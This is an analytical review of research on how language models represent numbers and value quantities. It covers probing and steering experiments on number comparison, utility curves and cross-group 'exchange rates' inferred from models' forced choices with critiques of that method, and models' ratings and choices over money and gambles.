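*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* describes a wider gap between what researchers can read from a model's hidden states and what the model answers. Each question compared a number in ordinary notation with one in scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². In seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a linear probe at the end of the question identified the larger number in 93.5 to 98.9 percent of new pairs, but the models answered only 50 to 70 percent correctly. GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model, reached 94 percent. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

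The prompt explains part of the gap. It included one worked example, and Llama-2 always chose the number in the same position as the example's correct answer, even when the researchers swapped the example's two numbers. All the models improved when given more examples, up to five, but the small ones stayed near chance when the numbers were within about 7 percent of each other.

The probes also suggest that models do more than read two positions off a scale when they compare numbers. When the researchers estimated each number separately and compared the estimates, accuracy fell to chance for numbers within about 15 percent of each other. A probe trained directly to predict which number was larger did much better in four of the seven models. Those four models seem to have computed the comparison internally, even when they gave the wrong answer.

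Training on 8,000 such pairs raised average accuracy from 57 to 92 percent. Accuracy rose to 95 percent when the training also rewarded hidden states from which a probe could read the correct comparison, though Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. Rewarding accurate estimates of each number's logarithm did not help, perhaps because those estimates were already good. The extra reward for comparisons also gave the models more practice at finding the right answer, so the improvement does not show that they use the direction the probe found. The researchers did not test this by altering hidden states directly.

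### Shifting a number's position

Cacioli shifted the models' states in 200 comparison questions by four different amounts along a probe's direction for number size, with ten random directions as a control. The registered version of the experiment failed because the models answered almost all of its digit questions correctly, which left little room for improvement. An exploratory version used the mixed-format questions instead.

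| Model and layer | Average change in answer probability | Ratio to random shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 2.8 points | 4.1 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 0.1 points | 1.2 |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 1.1 points | 2.9 |
| Mistral, layer 22 | 0.1 points | 2.3 |

In each model, distances matched the logarithmic pattern best in the second layer listed. The shifts had a small but specific effect in the earlier layers and almost none in that layer. Cacioli concluded that the models don't use the most orderly number line for comparison.

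The size of the change at Llama's layer 23 is uncertain. Cacioli's discussion gives it as 1.1 points, compared with 0.9 for random directions, but the results table gives 0.1. Both versions fit a ratio of 1.2. If the larger figure is right, shifting the state at that layer affected the answers, but shifting it along the number direction had little more effect than shifting it along random ones.

The choice of direction is a more serious limitation. Because the probe had only 26 numbers to fit, it fitted them perfectly at every layer, and many other directions would have too. Cacioli checked that the main axis of variation also followed the logarithms, with a correlation above 0.8, but tested only one direction per layer. A later layer could use a different direction, or combine several in a way that a single straight shift would miss.

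Results from other steering experiments also depend heavily on where and how strongly researchers intervene. Wu and colleagues added directions for concepts such as Paris to the hidden states of five Qwen3 models. At one fixed layer and strength, between 25 and 88 percent of the concepts passed their tests. When they chose the layer and strength using other concepts, the pass rates rose to between 71 and 100 percent. A weak effect at one layer is therefore poor evidence that a model does not use a representation.

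### A direction that controls the comparison

A more targeted experiment had a much larger effect. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 12 and 61 is". They trained a direction in layer 13 to change which number the model picked. They replaced 12's position along that direction with 99's, taken from another run, and left the rest of the hidden state alone. The model answered 12 instead of 61. Across 400 new cases, this kind of replacement switched the answer as intended 94 percent of the time.

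The model still wrote "12", not "99", so the patch changed which number it treated as larger without changing the digits it copied into the answer. This separates a number's size from its written form more clearly than Cacioli's experiment does.

The team also found that one attention head in layer 14 copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. The two sizes lie along nearly perpendicular directions there, so each pair of numbers is a point on a plane. Six neurons in layer 14 respond to particular regions of this plane, for example by comparing the numbers only within a limited range. Six more in layer 15 combine these partial results into a signal for which number is larger. Holding these 12 neurons fixed greatly weakened the effect of patching the plane.

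This sequence offers another explanation for Cacioli's weak effects in later layers. Qwen has largely finished the comparison by layer 15 of 28, so shifting the first number's own hidden state after that would come too late, however well the state represented the number's size. If Llama works similarly, Cacioli may have found little effect at layer 23 of 32 because the model had already compared the numbers. The choice of direction also matters. Cacioli used the main axis of variation as a check on the probe, but Hindupur and colleagues found that this axis had little effect on the answer for the first number, so they had to train a direction instead.

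The experiment shows that changing this direction is enough to change the comparison, but not that the model depends on it. A direction trained to change answers can work through a shortcut that the model does not normally use. Replacing the entire hidden state at the first number almost never produced the intended answer, so the successful patches mixed old and new information in a way that may not occur in ordinary text.

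This result also reveals little about compression. Hindupur and colleagues summarise positions along the direction with logarithmic curves, but a model could identify the larger number using any scale that keeps the numbers in order. Qwen answered all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers correctly, so there are no errors to show whether numbers closer in ratio were harder to compare. The patches show that a number's position can control the choice, but the effect of the spacing between positions remains untested.

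## Value curves fitted to models' choices between groups of people

A model can pick the larger of two rescues by comparing the numbers, but this does not show how much more it values that rescue. Economists can't observe people's values directly either, so one of their methods is to collect many choices and find the values that best explain them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) applied this method to 23 language models. It reports that the value a model gives to a quantity of some good often rises with the logarithm of the quantity, and that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life. Both results depend on how the paper inferred values from choices, though the first sounds like scope insensitivity and the second like prejudice.

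### From choices to a curve

Each question presents two outcomes, A and B, as "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model would prefer. The model must reply with a single letter. In the experiments on nationality, an outcome might be that 100 people from Japan are saved from terminal illness. The team asked each question 20 times, ten times with each outcome listed first, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

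They then fitted a random-utility model, which treats the value of each outcome as an average plus noise. If outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)]

The same kind of formula describes a person comparing two noisy numbers, but here the fitting procedure can set the average and the noise separately for every outcome. For example, if two outcomes have average utilities of 1.6 and 1.0 and both have a standard deviation of 0.5, the model should choose the first about 80 percent of the time. The procedure adjusts all the averages and standard deviations until the predicted percentages are as close as possible to the observed ones.

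Because comparing every pair would be expensive, the researchers asked about only 8,965 of the 124,750 pairs in their main set of 500 outcomes. They favoured pairs that seemed close in value and outcomes they had not yet compared often. The fitted utilities correctly predicted GPT-4o's preference in 92 percent of pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50 percent when the researchers replaced the model with random answers. GPT-4o's choices are therefore orderly overall. But the 500 outcomes include events as different as receiving a kayak and an asteroid hitting the Earth, so a high score is little evidence of how finely the model distinguishes 100 lives from 200.

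For the exchange rates, the team added a second step. They took the fitted utilities for different numbers N of people from group X and drew a logarithmic curve through them:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

Each group X has its own slope a_X and intercept b_X. The intercept is the utility of saving one person from the group. Each tenfold increase in the number of people saved adds 2.3 × a_X to the utility.

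### How well the logarithm fits

Mazeika and colleagues report that the logarithmic curve often fits very well. They illustrate this with GPT-4o's utilities for giving years of healthy life to 13 recipients, including Joe Biden, Beyoncé and the model itself. They do not plot the corresponding curves for nationalities or list the slopes and intercepts for any group.

The paper excludes any group whose curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. All 13 recipients passed, but the paper does not say how many groups failed in other experiments or models. Because of this exclusion, the exchange rates describe only groups whose values a logarithmic curve fit reasonably well.

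The limit is also fairly loose, so utilities that follow a curve with a different shape could pass. An error of 0.05 means that a typical utility lies about 0.22 from the fitted curve, on a scale that runs from roughly −3 to 3. If a model's utilities followed a power curve with an exponent of 0.3 and rose by two units between 0.1 and 10 years, the best logarithmic fit to five amounts evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale would have a mean squared error of 0.02. A good fit therefore shows that utility flattens out on the scale the method produces, but it doesn't show whether utility follows a logarithm or a moderately compressed power curve.

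A critic who reran the published code found another sign of noise. The fitted utilities sometimes ranked nearby amounts in the wrong order, such as a gift of 600,000 dollars above one of 800,000. When the critic asked about such pairs directly, the models chose the larger amount. The critic suggested requiring the fit to rank larger amounts higher, or fitting the logarithmic curve directly to the choices.

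The paper's first author replied that the dollar amounts often came out in the right order when the team compared every pair, and that the smaller sample was a compromise between accuracy and cost. A good reason for using two steps is that fitting the utilities first lets researchers check whether the utilities follow a logarithm instead of assuming it. The misordering is roughly what one would expect from the errors the method allows. With a slope of 0.5, the utilities of 600,000 and 800,000 dollars would differ by only 0.14, less than the typical error of 0.22. Such errors matter less for the overall slope, which depends on amounts that are much further apart.

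### Reading utilities from hidden states

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' hidden states contain their utilities. They gave models one outcome at a time, trained linear probes to predict the average and variance of its utility from the hidden state, and used those predictions to forecast the models' choices. The forecasts were close to chance for Llama-3.2-1B but improved with model size, and for the largest models they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. Predictions also improved in later layers.

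This suggests that large models compute something like an evaluation of an outcome even when they have nothing to compare it with. But part of the improvement with size may come from larger models' longer hidden states, which give a probe more entries to use. The researchers did not alter the states to see whether the choices changed, so the probes do not show that models use these values to choose.

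They also trained the probes on the mixed set of outcomes. A probe could do well on that set by separating outcomes about asteroid strikes from outcomes about kayaks, without representing how many people each one affects. The paper does not compare the gaps between the probes' utilities for saving 10, 100 and 1,000 people, which would be needed to connect the probes to scope insensitivity.

### What an exchange rate means

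An exchange rate answers the question of how many people from group Y a model treats as equal to a given number from group X. To find it, set the two utilities equal:

a_X ln N + b_X = a_Y ln M + b_Y

Solving for M gives

M = N^(a_X/a_Y) × exp[(b_X − b_Y)/a_Y]

If the two slopes are equal, the power of N is 1, so M is always the same multiple of N. If they differ, the rate depends on how many people are at stake. The table gives two made-up cases, both with a_Y equal to 0.5 and one person from X worth as much as 10 from Y.

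| People from X | Equal people from Y (a_X = 0.5) | Rate | Equal people from Y (a_X = 0.4) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 63 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 398 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 2,512 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 1.0 |

In the second case, "10 lives for 1" holds only for a single life. The preference for X disappears at 100,000 people and reverses above that, even though the slopes differ only slightly (0.4 against 0.5).

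Mazeika and colleagues give one rate for each pair of groups. They combine comparisons in both directions, so the rate from X to Y is the inverse of the rate from Y to X, but they do not state the number of people at which they calculate the rate. Without that number and the slopes, a reader cannot tell whether GPT-4o would treat 1,000 Japanese lives as equal to 10,000 American ones.

Some of the published rates also lie far outside the range of the questions. The axis on the chart of named individuals runs from 0.00001 to 1,000, while the plotted amounts run from about 0.1 to 10 years of healthy life, a 100-fold range. Any rate above 100 or below 0.01 therefore depends on extending the logarithmic curves beyond the plotted amounts.

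A weak response to numbers can also produce an extreme exchange rate. When the two curves have the same slope a, the rate is exp[(b_X − b_Y)/a]. Suppose a model slightly favours X, so that the intercepts differ by 0.5. The rate is 2.7 if the slope is 0.5, but 148 if the slope is 0.1. A rate of 148 could therefore come from a strong preference between groups, or from a mild preference combined with a weak response to the number of people.

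Choices within a single group could help separate these explanations. With noise of 0.5 for each outcome, a model would save 100 people rather than 10 from the same group 95 percent of the time if its slope were 0.5, but only 63 percent of the time if its slope were 0.1. The paper does not report these choices separately.

### Why a log curve does not prove scope insensitivity

It is tempting to read the logarithmic curve as a finding that models value the thousandth life far less than the first. But if the slopes are equal, a model that gives every life a fixed value would make exactly the same trades between certain outcomes. The utility can be rewritten as

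a ln N + b_X = a ln(N × w_X), where w_X = exp(b_X/a)

Because a logarithm always rises, the option with the larger N × w has the higher utility. In the table's first case, w is ten times as large for X as for Y. A chooser who adds up 10 points for each person from X and 1 point for each person from Y would therefore agree with the logarithmic chooser about every pair of rescues. The point-adding chooser would be unfair to people from Y but perfectly sensitive to scope.

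The paper's definitions allow for this. Mazeika and colleagues explain that preferences determine a utility function only up to changes that keep the outcomes in the same order. Taking logarithms is one such change.

Unequal slopes would be more informative, because the trades would then depend on the number of people, as in the table's second case, and no pair of fixed values per life could produce that pattern. But the slopes would show only how compressed one group's curve is relative to the other's. If both curves were equally compressed, the trades would look the same as proportional ones.

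The random-utility model fits how often a language model chooses each outcome, not just the order in which it ranks them. If a language model chooses 20 people over 10 as reliably as it chooses 2,000 over 1,000, and the noise is constant, the average utilities must be logarithmic. But, as with people's sense of number, the same pattern would appear if the values were proportional to the number of people and the noise grew with that number. The random-utility model used here allows for this because it gives each outcome its own amount of noise.

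Twenty answers per pair are also too few to measure large gaps. A model with a 98 percent chance of choosing the better outcome will choose it all 20 times in about two-thirds of cases, which looks the same as complete certainty. The utilities of two very unequal rescues therefore depend mainly on chains of closer comparisons with other outcomes.

Another way to test for compression is to compare lives with a good whose value curve is already known. The adviser who would pay 1 million dollars to save 10 people and only 3 million to save 1,000 reveals a problem because the answers are in money. The nationality experiments included outcomes in which the model receives money, but according to the first author, nearly all of these ranked below every rescue, so they could not show how many dollars 10 or 1,000 lives were worth. Money would also be an imperfect measure, since models may value it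 on a compressed scale too.

### Lotteries over lives

Choices that involve chance can distinguish between curves that agree about certain outcomes. Suppose a programme has an even chance of saving either 10 people or 1,000, and the alternative saves 100 people for certain. The programme saves 505 people on average, so a proportional curve favours it. If value is the logarithm of lives saved, the two options are exactly equal:

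½ ln 10 + ½ ln 1,000 = ln 100

A researcher could raise the guaranteed number of lives until the model switches to the certain option. The switch should come at 505 lives for a proportional curve, about 300 for a square-root curve and 100 for a logarithmic one. These numbers are far enough apart that the researcher should be able to identify the closest curve even if the model's choices are noisy.

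A low switching point could come from a flat value curve or from a preference for certainty. Changing the odds as well as the numbers would help to separate the two. Conversely, a model that compared only expected numbers of lives would switch at 505 whatever its value curve.

Mazeika and colleagues tested lotteries, but none they describe varies the number of lives. Their examples are a 50 percent chance of $100 and the outcome of a future US presidential election. They compared the utility a model gave each lottery with the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The gap was smaller in more capable models, both when the prompt stated the odds and when the model had to infer them.

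This is the best reason to take the shape of the fitted curves seriously. If utilities fitted to ordinary choices also predict choices between gambles, their spacing has a meaning beyond the order of the outcomes. A model with a logarithmic curve for lives should then treat the gamble above as equal to saving 100 people. But a model could behave consistently towards gambles for money and follow a different rule for lives. The prediction is easy to test but has not been tested, so the logarithmic curve for lives is still one of several that fit the choices.

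### Choosing an outcome or hearing the news

Critics also questioned whether models understood the questions as the researchers did. "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" could mean which group the model would rescue if it could rescue only one, or which piece of news would be more welcome. News that an American has been saved from malaria implies that an American had malaria, which is unusual and worrying. The same news about a Nigerian would not be surprising, so a model could prefer it without valuing Nigerian lives more.

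The critic who found the misordered amounts tested this by stating who would die under each option. For example, the choice might be between saving 600 people from the first group while 500 from the second die, and saving the 500 while the 600 die. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life equaled 6.2 American lives in the critic's rerun with the original wording, and 1.7 with the new wording. The value of a Nigerian life fell from 1.87 Japanese lives to 1.21. In a similar experiment on religion, one atheist life equaled 5.9 Christian lives with the original wording and 1.4 with the new wording.

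The first author replied that the team had deliberately asked about states of the world, relative to whatever the model assumed beforehand, and agreed that they should have been clearer about whether choosing one outcome ruled out the other. The author thought the malaria example did not apply to the actual prompts, because terminal illness occurs everywhere. Adding the words "who would otherwise die" had also made little difference to the rates. Mazeika and colleagues now list as a limitation that models may start from different assumptions about the world, but report that this causes little distortion in practice.

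The team has other evidence that its results are stable. GPT-4o's utilities for outcomes remained highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels A and B, or put the questions after long software logs. The utilities also stayed similar when the researchers replaced "Which option do you prefer?" with "Which of these choices would you select?"

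These results are compatible with the critic's, because small changes in utility produce large changes in an exchange rate. If the slope is 0.5, a rate of 6.2 corresponds to a difference of 0.91 between the two groups' intercepts, and a rate of 1.7 to a difference of 0.27. A shift of about 0.65 is modest on a scale from −3 to 3 and would barely affect the correlation across hundreds of unrelated outcomes, but it is enough to reduce the rate from about six lives for one to 1.7. The evidence therefore supports the ranking of outcomes better than the size of any particular rate.

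The news interpretation could also affect the shape of the curve. Doctors save many people from serious illness every day, so a report that they saved 1,000 more may change a model's beliefs about the world only slightly more than a report that they saved 10 more. The utility curve would then flatten even if the model valued every life equally. The critic compared the rates under the two wordings but not the slopes. Comparing the slopes would have shown whether making the tradeoff explicit also made the model more responsive to numbers.

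Answering such questions also differs from acting. Another critic pointed out that readers who hear that GPT-4o would trade 10 American lives for one Japanese life will expect the model to apply that rate when it advises on a military conflict, compares charities or sets safety standards for a company's workers. The forced choices test none of these tasks. The team also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This shows some consistency between two kinds of hypothetical question, but neither kind involves a real decision about lives.

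### When a model can answer "no preference"

In the earlier study, models could not answer that two rescues were equally good. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested the effect of adding that option. It asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, for every pair of the earlier study's 11 countries and in both orders. One version of the question had four answers, from a strong preference for the first option to a strong preference for the second. The other added "No preference" in the middle.

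Given four possible answers, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as it had in the earlier study, but given five, it answered "No preference" every time. Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent national preferences come largely from the question format, and warn against treating them as stable values of the model.

Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer to this kind of objection. When a model has no clear preference, it often chooses the same letter whichever order the options appear in. GPT-4o, for example, always chose A when the options were 3,000 dollars and a car, but it consistently took the money when the sum was 10,000 dollars and the car when it was 1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into an even split, and this made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices across many models. If GPT-4o were indifferent between nationalities in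 this way, the method should have given them equal utilities. It did not, so the forced choices reflect a real tendency, even if the model does not express it when it can remain neutral.

However, the tendency may be weak. Someone who slightly prefers one of two identical coffee cups might pick it every time and still tick "no preference" on a form. Developers also train models to avoid ranking nationalities, so GPT-4o may have treated the question as sensitive and given the acceptable answer. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

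The experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities or measure scope insensitivity, because both options always saved one person. With one life on each side, "No preference" fits any value curve, whether proportional or logarithmic, as long as the curve is the same for both countries. A better test would offer the neutral answer while varying the numbers, for example by comparing one Japanese person with five Americans. A model that values all lives equally should strongly prefer to save the five, while one that really values one Japanese life as much as 10 American lives should prefer to save the one. A model that still answered "No preference" would be avoiding the question or ignoring the numbers.

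### Answers after reasoning

The original prompts also required a single-letter reply, so models could not reason before answering. In the discussion with critics, the first author said that letting models reason first moved the exchange rates much closer to 1, and that the team would soon add these results to the paper. The author compared the two kinds of answer to people's quick intuitions and slower deliberation, and accepted that the models do not have a single utility function. The version published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later in 2025 contains no results with reasoning, so the size of the change is unclear.

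Other experiments suggest that reasoning can alter a model's preferences. In a separate task, Khan and colleagues asked five models to choose between versions of a job applicant's cover letter written to express different cultural values. Asking the models for two or three sentences of explanation significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions.

A rate near 1 would be a good sign for fairness between groups, but it would not show that models had become more sensitive to numbers. If two groups have identical logarithmic curves, the rate between them is exactly 1 at every quantity. The rate could also fall towards 1 either because nationality affects the model's choices less or because the number of people affects them more. Only the second change would mean less scope insensitivity, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which occurred.

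### The 2025 rerun

*LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, published by the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium in October 2025, applied the same method to newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast. It compared groups by race, sex, religion and immigration status. Large differences between groups remained, but they varied greatly between models.

GPT-5 valued the lives of all racial groups nearly equally, except those of white people, which it valued about one-twentieth as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 distinguished between more groups, valuing white lives at one-eighth of black lives and one-eighteenth of South Asian lives. Every model preferred saving women to saving men, and GPT-5 Mini did so by a ratio of more than four to one. Only Grok 4 Fast came close to treating people equally across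 both race and sex, and arctotherium suspects that its developer, xAI, intended this.

These rates may not measure how much a model values the people in each group. In the immigration test, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" most and "illegal aliens" second least. The two phrases describe largely the same people, so the model cannot be valuing each of their lives consistently. It seems to respond to the tone of the label, perhaps because the two phrases appear in very different kinds of text.

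In the fitted curves, a label that only made an outcome sound better or worse would raise or lower the intercept b and leave the slope a unchanged. The results could then mostly reflect how models react to descriptions of people rather than to numbers. arctotherium's headline figures are single ratios, like those in the original study, so they do not show whether the newer models' curves are steeper, flatter or differently shaped. The slopes for each group, together with choices between gambles over different numbers of lives, would show this.

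## How models value growing sums of money

The exchange-rate studies inferred values from choices between whole outcomes. A more direct method is to name one quantity and ask a model how good or bad it would be. Marks and Vollberg did this with sums of money from £0.20 to £12. A proportional answer is easy to identify for sums this small, since £12 buys about twelve times as much as £1.

Their prompts told the model that it would pick one of two shapes at random and would win a stated sum if it picked the right one. The model then rated how it would feel if it won, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Matching prompts asked about losses. Nine of the ten models had instruction tuning, and the researchers ran the task 30 times with each. They fitted a power curve to the pooled ratings, separately for gains and losses:

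rating of winning x = s × x^b

Here s is the rating of a £1 gain, and b is the compression exponent. The ratings show how models translate sums of money into words about feelings, but the researchers do not take them as evidence that models feel anything.

### Sums rated one at a time

When a model saw only one sum per prompt, the exponent b was between 0.01 and 0.37 in all nine tuned models. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, had an exponent of 0.16 for gains, which means that winning £12 counts as about 1.5 times as good as winning £1. The least compressed curve was Llama 4 Maverick's for losses, where losing £12 was still only 2.5 times as bad as losing £1. At the other extreme, GPT-4o mini's fitted curve puts a win of 20 pence at about 46 out of 50, which leaves only about 4 points for all larger wins.

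The usual human benchmark is an exponent of 0.88, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 for prospect theory. At that exponent, £12 is worth 8.9 times as much as £1. Some later estimates are closer to 1, at which value grows in proportion to money. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) cites an exponent of 0.975 for losses and a meta-analysis in which 14 percent of the estimates for gains and 24 percent of those for losses were 1 or higher. These figures come from people's choices between gambles, so it is fairer to compare them with models' choices than with models' ratings.

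The rating scale may have produced some of the flattening. It stops at 50, and the model is given one sum at a time, with no indication that £12 is the largest. If it reserves the top of the scale for life-changing sums, its ratings for small sums will be close together. The limit itself explains less, because GPT-5.2's curve rises from 14 at £1 to only about 30 at £12. The scale has the same limit for gains and losses, so it also cannot explain why eight of the nine models rated a £1 gain more strongly than a £1 loss. Gemini 3 Flash gave the gain 38 points and the loss 13, whereas people in the same task rate gains and losses about equally. Marks and Vollberg did not repeat the task with an unbounded scale, which would have tested the scale's effect directly.

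Alternatively, models may give a fixed number of points for any win. Suppose a model gives 20 points for winning and one more for each pound. It would rate £1 at 21 and £12 at 32, again a ratio of about 1.5, even though every extra pound counts the same. None of the curves the researchers compared included a fixed bonus, so the low exponents could partly reflect the difference between winning and losing rather than a weakening response to each extra pound.

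The tenth model, Llama 3.1 405B, had no instruction tuning. Its exponent was about 0.07, which means it valued £12 only 1.2 times as much as £1. Instruction tuning therefore can't be the only source of the compression. This result is preliminary because it comes from an earlier set of prompts that did not state the odds of winning, and the provider withdrew the model before the researchers could retest it.

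### Why log utility does not justify these curves

Some curvature in the value of money is reasonable, and economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of wealth. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) places the logarithm in a standard family of utility curves, the rest of which are power curves. The implications depend on whether the curve applies to a person's total wealth or only to the prize. If it applies to total wealth W, then £12 is worth this many times as much as £1:

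[ln(W + 12) − ln W] / [ln(W + 1) − ln W]

For someone with £20,000, the ratio is 11.997, because any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small range. The ratio would fall to 1.5, as in GPT-5 nano's ratings, only if the person's entire wealth were less than one penny. A strongly curved valuation could be defensible for large sums, since a windfall of £240,000 is worth only 3.7 times as much as one of £20,000 to the person with £20,000.

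Researchers sometimes use the prize in place of wealth in the utility formula, as *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) does. This can produce strong curvature at any scale, even for pennies. But it treats the person as having no other money, so the fact that extra money matters less to richer people no longer justifies the curve. The case for valuing lives in proportion to their number is moral, and wealth doesn't justify departing from that standard at any scale.

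### Ratings with other sums in view

Marks and Vollberg tested GPT-5 nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in two further conditions. In the memory condition, the models still rated one sum per prompt, but each prompt included their earlier answers. In joint evaluation, they rated all 40 gains and losses in a single numbered list. In a second task, both models rated finding out that they owned a stock that had risen or fallen by 0.2 to 12 percent.

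| Model and outcome | b, rated alone | b, earlier ratings in view | b, all rated together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, winning pounds | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano, losing pounds | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5, winning pounds | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Kimi K2.5, losing pounds | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano, stock rises | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 nano, stock falls | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
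| Kimi K2.5, stock rises | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Kimi K2.5, stock falls | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

In joint evaluation, Kimi's exponent for gains is 0.96, which makes £12 feel about 11 times as good as £1. In the memory condition, the exponents for pounds make it feel 2.3 to 4 times as good. People show a similar shift when they value dictionaries or polar bears side by side instead of separately. The sums were the same in all three conditions, which is relevant to what causes the compression.

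Some of the near-perfect straight lines in joint evaluation come from copying. In 25 of its 30 runs with pounds, GPT-5 nano gave the amount back as the rating, so winning £12 scored +12 and losing £12 scored −12. It did the same in 13 of 30 runs in the stock task. This produces a straight line without any judgement of what the money is worth. The change of format may have encouraged copying, because the model had to return a bare list of whole numbers instead of a single answer.

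The memory condition partly controls for this, since models still gave one rating at a time. On average, the curves partly straightened there too, but individual runs differed widely. Some were almost linear, while in others the rating jumped at small sums and then barely moved. The prompts also grew longer as the history built up, although it isn't obvious why length alone would straighten a curve. Only two models were tested in these conditions, so the experiment shows that comparison can make ratings nearly proportional, but not how common this is.

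Choices can depend on comparison in a similar way. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens, an invented currency. Early GPT models came closer to maximising the expected number of tokens when they saw all eleven sure amounts in one prompt, and when the prompt asked them to reason before answering. By GPT-5.6, choices were close to that standard in every format. Not all newer models are this consistent. Changing the format moved Claude Opus 5's switching point between the gamble and the sure amount by about 1.5 tokens.

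### Choices between small gambles

If models chose according to the ratings they gave to single sums, they would turn down some very good bets. At an exponent of 0.16, a 50 percent chance of £10 is worth only as much as a certain 13 pence. But in the choice task that Marks and Vollberg ran alongside the ratings, GPT-5 nano took 99.9 percent of the gambles with a higher expected value than the sure option and 0.2 percent of those with a lower one.

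GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 also mostly followed expected value, taking at least 94 percent of the better gambles and at most 10 percent of the worse ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B followed it less closely. GPT-4o mini took more than half of even the worse gambles, and Llama 4 Maverick seldom gambled. When the expected values were equal, most models preferred the sure option. A strongly curved value function would also have made them refuse gambles that were slightly better, so for the models that rarely refused those, the preference looks more like a way of breaking ties.

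The researchers also fitted prospect-theory curves to the choices, and the exponents for gains ranged from 0.22 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These numbers reveal little about how models value larger sums. They come from gambles with an even chance of winning G or losing L, where the alternative was to get nothing. The formula for the value of such a gamble is

½ × G^b − ½ × λ × L^b

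where λ is the extra weight on losses. In people λ is about 2, but in most of these models it was close to 1. If λ is exactly 1, the gamble is worth taking whenever G is larger than L, whatever b is. The exponent then affects only how consistently the model should make each choice. GPT-5 nano's fitted exponent of 0.51, for example, would make an even chance of £10 worth a sure £2.60. Since the model took almost every gamble with the higher expected value, it can't have been using that curve to choose.

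Marks and Vollberg tested whether ratings influenced choices by building a choice model from each run's own fitted ratings. The memory condition is the most informative because the ratings are in the prompt when the language model chooses. For GPT-5 nano, the rating-based model predicted 71 percent of choices about pounds, compared with 93 percent for a prospect-theory model based on money. For Kimi K2.5, the rating-based model predicted 86 percent and the prospect-theory model 76 percent. But prospect-theory curves fitted separately to each run outperformed the rating-based model, even after a penalty for their extra parameters, so differences in how Kimi valued money from run to run could explain its result.

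Kimi's earlier answers may also have affected which gambles it took. When they were in view, it took 74 percent of the better gambles, down from 94, and 26 percent of the worse ones, up from 10. Those answers included past choices as well as ratings, so the comparison doesn't show that the ratings caused the change.

Ratings became more proportional when models could compare sums, and a choice always involves comparing two options. The ratings that differ most from the choices are those that models gave without any comparison. These results therefore don't prove that models hold one value for rating and another for choosing.

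### Choices over larger sums

Small gambles may also be too easy to treat as arithmetic. In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) tested 54 models and found that they often handled $10 gambles as maths problems. Their answers most often maximised expected value, though some maximised log utility. Clear differences between models appeared only with prizes of $1,000 or more.

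At that scale, log utility and expected value give very different valuations. One of the team's gambles was a 1 percent chance of $10 million, which has an expected value of $100,000. Under log utility, it is worth only about $4,700 to someone who already has $100,000. A model that refuses to pay more than that is not necessarily mistaken.

Mikaelson and colleagues varied the stakes more systematically, using gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, with equal probability. They looked for the sure amount that the model treated as equal to the gamble. The shortfall in the table is how far this amount fell below the expected value, and each exponent is that of the power curve over the prize that would produce the shortfall.

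| Model | Shortfall at $10 | Implied b | Shortfall at $10 million | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | 1 | 8% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 0.6 | 15% | −0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 0.25 | 24% | −0.9 |

The two other models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 percent of expected value at every scale.

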